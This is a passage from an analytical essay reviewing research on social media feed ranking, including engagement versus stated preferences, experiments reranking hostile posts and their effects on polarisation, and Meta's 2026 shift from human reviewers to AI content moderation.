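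Among the real participants, a person's values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed. People evidently follow accounts that broadly share their values. The correlation with the values in posts that X amplified was −0.150. The next table splits the results by party.

| Correlation with a person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
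| What X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What X amplified, in a repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The gap between the parties is the more secure finding because it appeared in both studies. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in both studies and changed sign between them. Epstein and colleagues also describe a single amplification figure for each value, so they compared every participant with X's general pattern. This comparison is good evidence that the pattern suits some people's values better than others', but weaker evidence that X chose the wrong posts for a particular user.

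Participants thought the algorithm matched their values slightly, with correlations of 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats. They noticed that the parties' experiences differed but underestimated how poorly the algorithm matched their values.

### How much replies can explain

Likes and reposts made up about 93% of the interactions recorded in the study, and both were clearly in line with people's values. This contradicts the summary in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which says the study found that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. A platform that learned only from likes and reposts might produce a feed much closer to what its users say they care about.

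Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but under Twitter's 2023 replacement weights, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that the feedback loop in which angry replies lead to more infuriating posts is strongest for Democrats.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 interactions by 149 people, so if 6.8% were replies, the conclusions about replying are based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. In their data, posts that were popular across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so the model could have been relying on general popularity rather than on each Democrat's own angry replies.

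The data also predate X's new ranking model and the extra weight X gave to friends' posts in July 2026. Nikita Bier's statement that the problem is "no longer true" may be right, but checking it would require new data. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein stressed that the study was observational. He also warned that ranking by values could produce "value echo chambers", much as Milli and colleagues' third feed favoured the reader's own side.

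### Choosing news for somebody else

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had not engaged with them any more than with unreliable ones.

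The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers left out four people who didn't have one. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality type of post after giving that type no more than one coin. Ten coins spread as evenly as possible over eight posts leave six with one coin each, so a person with no strong preferences could easily qualify.

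In interviews, participants then arranged a feed for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with the same posts sorted by Facebook engagement. The participants' feeds resembled that order less than random feeds did. They placed trustworthy sources nearer the top and were about as politically mixed as the engagement-based feed.

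This seems to conflict with the one-sided feeds in the Twitter audit, but the two groups had different tasks. Milli and colleagues asked participants what they wanted to see themselves. Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a good feed for someone else while a researcher watched, using 15 posts selected to include both parties. People may sincerely think a news feed should be balanced and still not want to read the other side. Both attitudes count as "stated preferences", so a platform that relies on stated preferences has to choose which one to ask about.

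### Hiding toxic posts

Engagement ranking may give people hostile posts they don't really want, but two experiments with browser extensions suggest that removing those posts does not clearly leave people better off.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic text from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The 742 participants did not know when hiding began. The extension removed about 7% of what the treated users would have seen. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, while their time on related sites that the extension did not filter rose by 1.8 minutes. The toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

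On the revealed-preference view, people used Facebook less because the filter had made it worse. To test this, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for doing so. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts. There was some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests they disliked reading it. There was no such difference for a post with swearing, which people found more entertaining than a milder version. So curiosity can lead people to open the comments on posts they would rather not read, but not every post classified as toxic is unwelcome.

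A later experiment measured mental health instead of use. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. For six weeks, the extension hid from some of them every post or comment that scored above 0.33 on Perspective's toxicity scale, which cut the toxic share of what they saw from about 8% to almost nothing. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the share with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points. Some people in the control group had the same amount of content hidden at random, and their symptoms did not get worse, so the harm seems to have come from losing toxic posts in particular.

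The most likely reason is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations among participants the researchers surveyed before and after. The harm was also greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other personal accounts. Most toxic political posts with a clear leaning favoured the user's own side, and these are the hostile posts that remained in Milli and colleagues' stated preference feed. Perspective's mistakes may also have contributed, because the filter probably hid some affectionate swearing between friends.

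Defenders of engagement ranking can fairly cite this result against the assumption that hostile posts give readers nothing. It doesn't show that engagement ranking serves people well, because both groups kept the platforms' usual ranking and the extension didn't replace the posts it hid with anything better. The researchers studied desktop users of social media and did not measure effects on the targets of the abuse. They suggest putting a warning on toxic posts instead of hiding them, and treating posts from friends more leniently.

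### Why surveys can mislead too

Some of the mismatch between engagement and stated values may come from flaws in the survey. Paid participants who answer the same questions about twenty tweets get tired, and they may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy conflict.

A person's values don't determine what she wants to read, either. A woman who puts equality first may often reply to posts that attack it. Epstein and colleagues' measure counts those replies as out of line with her values, but she may be replying *because* of those values and consider it time well spent. Milli and colleagues' finding is harder to explain away, since they asked people directly whether they wanted such tweets, and people were less likely to say yes for the political ones that Twitter picked.

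Engagement also often matches satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that viewers engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with videos they called unsatisfying. A platform could therefore keep behaviour as its main evidence and use surveys to find the subjects, such as politics, where engagement and satisfaction differ.

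People may also act more in line with what they say they want when a feed makes that easy. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that prompts people to reflect while they scroll and adjusts the feed to their answers. Content they had asked for made up 49% of what they saw and 59% of their viewing time, compared with 20% and 21% for people without the tool. Results varied widely between participants, but on average the content they had asked for took up a larger share of their viewing time than of their feed. If this holds up in larger trials, some of the gap between what people watch and what they say they want comes from what the feed offers them.

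### What a fair test would need

A fair test would randomly assign people to an engagement feed or a stated preference feed for several months. Both feeds would need to draw on everything the platform could show, because a choice among twenty tweets is weak evidence about a choice among millions. The stated preference feed would also need a model that predicts people's answers as well as the platform's model predicts their clicks. Otherwise the test would partly measure the difference in quality between the two models.

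X could test whether replies cause the mismatch by changing only the weight its ranker gives them for a random group of users, then checking whether those users' feeds move closer to their values. Outsiders can run X's published ranker, but they can't change what X's users see.

The researchers would then need several measures of how well each feed served people. They could ask about individual posts and, some hours later, about the whole session. Regret is a useful measure because it compares what someone did with what she had meant to do. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 34,000 phone screenshots in which about 60% of sessions drifted from their original purpose, and regret was highest when use departed from what the person had intended. The researchers could also let everyone try both feeds without labels and choose one to keep, then offer the choice again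 a month later. Someone who has used both feeds can better say what she wants than someone answering a survey about a feed she has never used. The researchers should also measure mental health and the effects on people whom the posts attack, who may not be in either group.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes a smaller comparison of this kind. Some people got recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and others based on what they ideally wanted. The first group was more likely to choose the recommended items and enjoyed them more. The second felt their time was better spent and was more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Enjoyment and time well spent are both self-reported, so asking people doesn't always produce a single answer. Before a platform runs such a test, it has to decide which of the two counts as serving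 users better.

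## Does a change of ranking change people's views?

If a feed makes a reader dislike people who vote differently, or changes her opinion of a war, it also affects people who never open the app, whereas a feed that only wastes her evening harms mostly her. The size of these effects on views therefore matters to arguments about who should control ranking.

Most experiments on this subject measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

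### How to experiment on a feed

A platform can randomly give millions of users different feeds, on every device they own, and later compare their answers to the same questions. Academics who work with a platform share that advantage, but they can test only what the company allows, and the company can change its algorithm during the study.

Researchers have found three ways to test a change of ranking without the platform's permission. They can pay people to use one of the feeds a platform already offers, build their own feed on an open network such as Bluesky, or ask people to install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts each batch of posts and sends the text to the researchers' server. A language model scores the posts, and the server returns them in a new order a few seconds later. The extension doesn't affect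 the feed on the participant's phone.

### Meta's experiments in 2020

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments on Meta's platforms limited reshared posts, demoted posts from like-minded sources or removed political adverts. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that these changes didn't affect political attitudes either.

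These large experiments on real users are good evidence that such changes have little effect over the course of a campaign, but weaker evidence that ranking has no political effect. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud, and that the chronological-feed study did not account for them. For part of the period, the study may have compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm. The participants had also used the ranked feed before the experiment began, so the study could not show how the algorithm affects new users.

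### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could test both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. About three-quarters of their participants already used the algorithmic feed, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a feed and paid them to keep to it for the seven weeks. This switched some participants to the algorithmic feed and others to the chronological one. The rest kept their usual feed and served as comparison groups.

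The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, on the 4,965 people who finished the study. A positive number means more conservative views or, in the last row, more partisanship and polarisation.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
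| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All these views combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the changes in the right-hand column was statistically significant. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those moved to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Those who moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

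The accounts that people followed help to explain why turning the algorithm off did not reverse the change. X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% in the chronological feed to 17.1%, and liberal posts from 32% to 33%. It cut posts from news organisations from 27% to 11% and showed more posts from political activists. People who were new to the algorithm then began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them.

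If a woman follows an activist because the algorithm showed her one of his posts, she will still see his posts after she switches to a chronological feed. The researchers examined the chronological feeds of participants who shared them and had begun the study with that setting. Those moved to the algorithm ended up with 60% more posts by conservative accounts in these feeds than those who had stayed. Long-standing users of the algorithm had probably followed such accounts before the study began, which would explain why turning it off made little difference. The same could be true of the Meta experiment.

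Gauthier and colleagues also acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when they lose it. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and off, but it can't rule out differences in personality. A stronger test would turn the algorithm on for new users and, some months later, turn it off for a random half of them.

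### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching from one feed to another changes many things at once, so it can't show which kind of post affects people's views. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) isolated one kind in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users had a browser extension that could move posts expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity". The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days so that the researchers could record how people felt beforehand.

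The study consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the details. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In the other, it added about eleven hostile posts a day, taken from the feeds of participants who supported the same party, which raised exposure by 23%.

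On the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did. People who had seen more hostile posts rated them 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group did. The 95% confidence intervals ran from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and from about 0.2 to 4.8, so either effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The results are more convincing together, because feelings moved in the predicted direction both times. About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

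Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects to about three years of the long-term change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. The study can't show whether the effects last, because the researchers didn't survey participants again later. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people less angry and sad while they were scrolling, and seeing more had the opposite effect, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers found no significant change in any of seven related attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices, after correcting for the number of tests.

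The evidence on engagement is less clear. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people whose feeds showed fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. In the earlier version of the paper, this group spent 42 minutes a day on X and its control group spent 47, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Five rankings for six months

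A ten-day study on one platform cannot show whether such effects would last or appear elsewhere. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and covered Facebook, X and Reddit. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose ranking methods, chose three with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five methods or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual ranking.

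| Method | What the extension did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | moved up posts and comments that Perspective scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat | not significant |
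| Diverse Approval | replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | not significant |
| Add News | inserted posts from 95 news organisations across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five methods, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If feelings followed a bell curve, a random person with a changed feed would be less polarised than a random person in the control group about 50.8% of the time. On the thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because participants felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the effect that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that 2.1-degree effect counted only feelings towards the other party.

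The estimated effects of all five methods were in the same direction, which is encouraging. But the researchers compared all five with the same control group, so if that group happened to be unusually polarised by the end, every method would have looked better. Also, only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants completed the final survey, although the proportion who answered a follow-up survey was about the same with and without a changed feed.

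The effects on engagement were small. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X, although Diverse Approval reduced the time they spent there. A platform therefore can't assume that less divisive ranking will always reduce the time people spend on it. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

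There was no significant change in several other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, and beliefs about how much the other party supports it. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* predicts larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because it would then cover phones, where most people use social media. Less polarised users might also share less divisive material, and politicians and journalists might write differently if conciliatory posts reached more people. These predictions are plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test them. Writers could also learn to imitate whatever the model scores as conciliatory,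 as some already write posts to attract replies. Some of the Challenge's team are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky and related apps, which may provide better evidence.

### What people think others believe

A feed could also affect people's beliefs about one another without changing their own politics. This was the main question for Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky and built the three feeds themselves, so no company controlled the ranking. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, each person used a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed that gave less space to toxic posts and to people who post very often.

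The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and almost 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. After the election, people with the engagement feed also perceived more dislike between the parties than people with the chronological feed did. The differences were about 3.5 to 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, according to a summary of Brady and colleagues' work.

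Brady and colleagues also asked participants how acceptable they found toxic political posts, and how acceptable they thought other Bluesky users found them. People with the engagement feed were about five points less accurate about other users' opinions. They thought other users were less tolerant of such posts than they really were. The researchers had expected them to see many toxic posts and conclude that other people approved of them. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady suggests that toxic posts often start arguments, and that readers take the arguments as a sign of disapproval.

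Reducing divisive posts can also mislead people about what is normal to post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes experiments on a simulated platform with 7,295 people. Engagement ranking led them to overestimate how normal it was to post moralising and emotional political content. A bridging algorithm reduced this content but led people to underestimate how normal some of it was.

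On Bluesky, none of the feeds significantly changed how participants liked, shared or posted. Only 13.6% of them ever engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. The study could rule out large changes in behaviour but not small ones. It also had too few participants to reveal much about their own dislike of the other party. A journal referee had warned beforehand that comparable studies with many more participants found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, and the researchers made perceived animosity a main outcome instead.

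### Why the results differ

Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* says that the conclusions of Piccardi and colleagues contradict the Meta research. But the two studies changed different things, so both can be right. A chronological feed still contains hostile posts from the accounts a person follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all the posts their model classified as hostile. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted on the same page, similarly argues that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect.

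Add News reduced polarisation without moving any hostile posts down, which complicates this explanation. The extra news may have diluted the hostile posts, or reading about politics from a reporter may affect people differently from reading about it from an activist. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

The null results on polarisation also do not rule out a small effect. A calculation from the published figures indicates that Gauthier and colleagues' study of X could not exclude an effect of around 0.03 standard deviations in either direction, about the size of the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The comparison is approximate because Gauthier and colleagues' measure combined polarisation with party loyalty. Still, a very small effect on polarisation would fit both studies, while a large one would not fit the study of X.

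The effect also depends on what people's feeds were like before the change. The shift in policy views appeared only among people who were new to X's algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. Someone whose feed is mostly football already sees few hostile political posts, so the average effect across all X users would probably be smaller.

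Some attitudes may also be easier to change than others. Many Americans have supported one party and disliked the other for decades, but in the summer of 2023 they were still forming opinions about new criminal cases and a recent war. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is one reason views on current events changed but party loyalty did not. A thermometer reading taken the day after a week of calmer posts may also reflect a passing mood.

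The six-month study may have found a smaller effect because the calmer feed made up less of what its participants saw. They could keep scrolling through their usual feeds on their phones, whereas Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in the browser, where the extension worked. The smaller effect therefore does not by itself show that the benefits of a calmer feed fade. Testing that would require an experiment that varied only the length of treatment.

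The platform and the date limit what anyone can conclude about feeds today. Gauthier and colleagues studied X about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump and well before X replaced its ranking model. Their study shows that a feed algorithm can change policy views, but not whether X's present algorithm does, or in which direction. Bluesky's users lean left, and all these experiments took place in the United States, most of them around an election. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which engagement ranking led to more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any alternative tested. The result supports the general concern about engagement ranking, but can't show how large the effect would be on a particular platform.

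### Who decided that a post was hostile?

Each experiment that targeted certain posts had to define them, and people disagree about such definitions as much as they do about toxicity. Piccardi and colleagues based their definition on political scientists' surveys. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) had already turned survey measures of anti-democratic attitudes into instructions for a ranking system. For the experiment on X, the language model GPT-3.5 answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, such as whether it expressed dislike of the other party's supporters, distrust of people in general or opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as hostile if at least four answers were "yes".

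Suppose someone writes, "They cheered when the court took away our rights. Don't compromise with them, and don't invite them to dinner." GPT-3.5 might answer "yes" for dislike of opponents, opposition to cooperation and reluctance to mix with the other side. It might also answer "yes" for "biased evaluation of politicized facts", which under its instructions may include discussing "a controversial issue with a certain political stance". That describes a great deal of ordinary political argument. A post with three "yes" answers stays where it is, but with a fourth, the extension moves it down by its position times its score times ten, so a post in third place drops 120 places. If GPT-3.5 took more than eight seconds to answer a question, the software recorded a "no", so a slow reply could also keep the post in place.

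The model labelled 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. Republicans may have been seeing more hostile posts, or the definitions may have fitted hostility from the right better than hostility from the left. The rates alone don't show which explanation is right. The researchers found that the model's scores correlated well with human judgements, but those judgements could have the same slant because they were based on the same definitions. The reranking affected both parties' supporters about equally, but that result is about readers' feelings, not whether the labels were fair.

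The Prosocial Ranking Challenge relied on similar judgements. Stray and colleagues dropped Perspective's "nuance" score because it mostly detected long comments, and its "profanity" score because it flagged too many constructive ones. For Diverse Approval, GPT-4o-mini predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, and a post needed at least 3 for both. Unlike Community Notes, this method used a model's predictions of each side's views, which the team did not systematically check. Add News depended on two organisations' opinions of which news outlets were reliable.

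The experimental results stand despite these problems, because moving the flagged posts changed how people felt about the other party, whatever GPT-3.5 was detecting. But a platform using the method would have to defend the definition to people whose posts it demoted, and some of them would say that coldness towards a party they consider dangerous is justified. The platform could answer that affective polarisation harms democracy, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far it leads people to support violence or undemocratic acts. Their own experiment reduced polarisation without significantly changing support for violence.

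Brady and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they first called their new feed "representative". Referees objected that a feed designed to show fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones was not a representative sample of what people write, and the researchers renamed it. Brady still told Kellogg Insight that the team was "not making any claims about what is good or bad" and was only reducing the influence of extreme users. But the feed also used Perspective's scores to filter toxic posts, and the survey gave participants Perspective's definition of toxicity.

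## Can AI models apply disputed rules as well as people?

GPT-3.5 decided which posts were hostile in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people. Meta is now having language models make similar decisions about posts across Facebook and Instagram. This can spare many people very unpleasant work if the models apply disputed rules as well as human reviewers do, but a model that applies them less well can repeat the same error on every similar post.

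### What Meta changed in 2026

In March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would hand more content enforcement to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Those vendors have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta had used AI for years to detect spam and abuse, but the new systems also take over decisions that reviewers used to make. Meta promised to deploy them only after they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. It said its rules would stay the same and people would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals from users who had lost their accounts.

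In June the Financial Times reported that Meta had sped up its plans to replace human review with AI. According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), people familiar with the matter said that language models had already taken over about half of the requests for human review. For some types of content, human review could fall by more than 90%, and the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also applies the 90% figure to specific content formats and gives the end of the year as the target. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) refers to staff, but his article describes a share of review tasks, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten reviewers will lose their jobs.

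Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The cuts included members of the integrity teams, which deal with hate speech, harassment and disinformation, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups.

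### Why results on scams don't settle hate speech

Meta published early test results in March. Its new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. In one example, a system recognised a stolen account from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which a reviewer might have thought harmless on its own.

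None of these results covers hate speech. In most of the examples, better evidence can show who is right. Whether a website belongs to the shop whose logo it displays is a matter of fact, so software that can check the address, prices and logo together has an advantage. But two reviewers can have the same evidence about a remark on immigrants and still disagree about whether it is an attack.

Scams can also be hard to recognise from text alone. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Their average kappa across eight languages was only 0.25 for scams, compared with 0.47 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. Kappa is often low for rare categories, and raw agreement about scams was above 97%. Someone could settle whether a tweet is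 a scam by investigating the sender, but that wouldn't settle a dispute over a joke about a religion.

### What counts as a mistake

In November Meta told the Guardian that its AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content", and found 10% more actual violations, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta's statement doesn't break these averages down by language or type of violation.

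To count mistakes, Meta needs a correct answer for each post, and for hate speech that answer is somebody's judgement. Suppose 60% of trained reviewers would say that a post breaks the rule and 40% would say it doesn't, and that Meta treats the answer of one randomly chosen reviewer as correct. A second reviewer would give a different answer in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A model that always labels the post as breaking the rule would differ from the first reviewer in only 40%. It would make about 17% fewer "mistakes" than the second reviewer, only because it always gives the majority answer.

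People who favour one written rule have good reason to want that gain in consistency, but it differs from the gain in the scam tests, where the software found evidence that reviewers had missed. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. If so, the model may have learned any misreading that most moderators share. A test scored against similar moderators' answers would count that misreading as correct.

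An average can also hide a decline for one group. In this invented example, reviewers and a model judge the same 10,000 posts:

| Posts | Number | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a widely spoken language | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 720 (8%) |
| In a less common language | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 150 (15%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 870 (8.7%) |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on posts in the less common language. Overall mistakes could also fall while the model got worse on hate speech, if it improved enough on scams. If cheaper review allowed Meta to check twice as many posts at the model's error rate, the total number of mistakes would rise from 1,000 to 1,740.

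Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how much prohibited content people see. If these models miss the same kind of insult as the models that remove posts, Meta's reports will understate how common that kind of insult is.

### What Meta's employees and outside groups report

Employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account, according to Harrison Dupré. They said the AI systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half their staff. One employee tried to contact other teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. Another said it had become much harder to reach someone who could fix a mistaken decision, even for users who knew people at Meta.

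These employees can see problems that don't show up in an average, and Meta's published figures can't be used to check their complaint about languages. But people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may judge the replacement harshly, and they are more likely to hear about its failures than its successes. Their accounts are good evidence that serious mistakes happen, but weak evidence about whether mistakes have become more common.

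bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds that groups monitoring censorship saw a surge in restricted accounts around political events in Brazil, Turkey, the EU and the United States. One of them, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. More people may have reported takedowns to the group as it became better known, and the count doesn't show how many of the decisions were wrong or whether AI made them.

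Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules, and called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy "baseless". It added that users can appeal. Human reviewers have usually handled those appeals, so this safeguard depends partly on how many reviewers Meta keeps.

In South Asia, critics worry more about abuse that Meta leaves up. According to APC, anti-Muslim propaganda spread on Facebook in Sri Lanka in 2018, before riots that reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. A consultancy that Meta hired found that Facebook had only two reviewers for posts in Sinhala, the country's main language. In India in 2024, Meta approved 14 of 22 submitted ads that abused Muslims and called for their elimination, and three more after minor changes. The ads were in English and four Indian languages. In Pakistan, many Urdu posts inciting violence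 stay up even after users report them.

APC fears that Meta's cuts will make such failures more common. Yet Sri Lanka's problem in 2018 was partly a shortage of reviewers, which AI could help to solve. Meta says that it previously covered about 80 languages, and that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can learn regional slang and code words. This could greatly help people whose languages Meta had neglected, but wider coverage doesn't guarantee equally good verdicts in every language.

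Better language skills also wouldn't solve every problem that APC describes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Meta had been reluctant to enforce its hate-speech rules against several politicians from India's ruling party. Meta would face the same political pressure when deciding how its models should treat a minister's post.

### The reviewers being replaced

Low-paid employees of outside companies do much of this work, so it would be unfair to compare the models with an ideal reviewer who has plenty of time and knows the culture. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta outsourced moderation in Kenya to Sama, a company critics have called a "sweatshop" because of how it treated its staff. Futurism, the magazine she writes for, has also reported that former moderators sued Facebook, saying the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder.

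Reviewers also have little time. In a simulation, Tonneau and colleagues assumed that each reviewer handles 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, and that three people judge every tweet. They think this is probably more effort than platforms spend. If so, many real decisions come from people who work faster or without a second opinion.

Meta says AI is better suited than people to repetitive reviews of graphic content. Sparing people this work is a strong reason to switch to AI, even if the models are no more accurate. But people may still have to look at disturbing material to label training data. Futurism has reported that contractors who did this kind of work for OpenAI complained of psychological harm and pay of $2 an hour.

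Platforms that relied on reviewers also left most hate speech up. When Tonneau and colleagues checked the tweets again after five months, 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone, including any deleted by the users who posted them. After adjusting for other differences, they found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than neutral tweets and adult content 17 points more likely, while hateful tweets were hardly more likely. Leaked documents suggest that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

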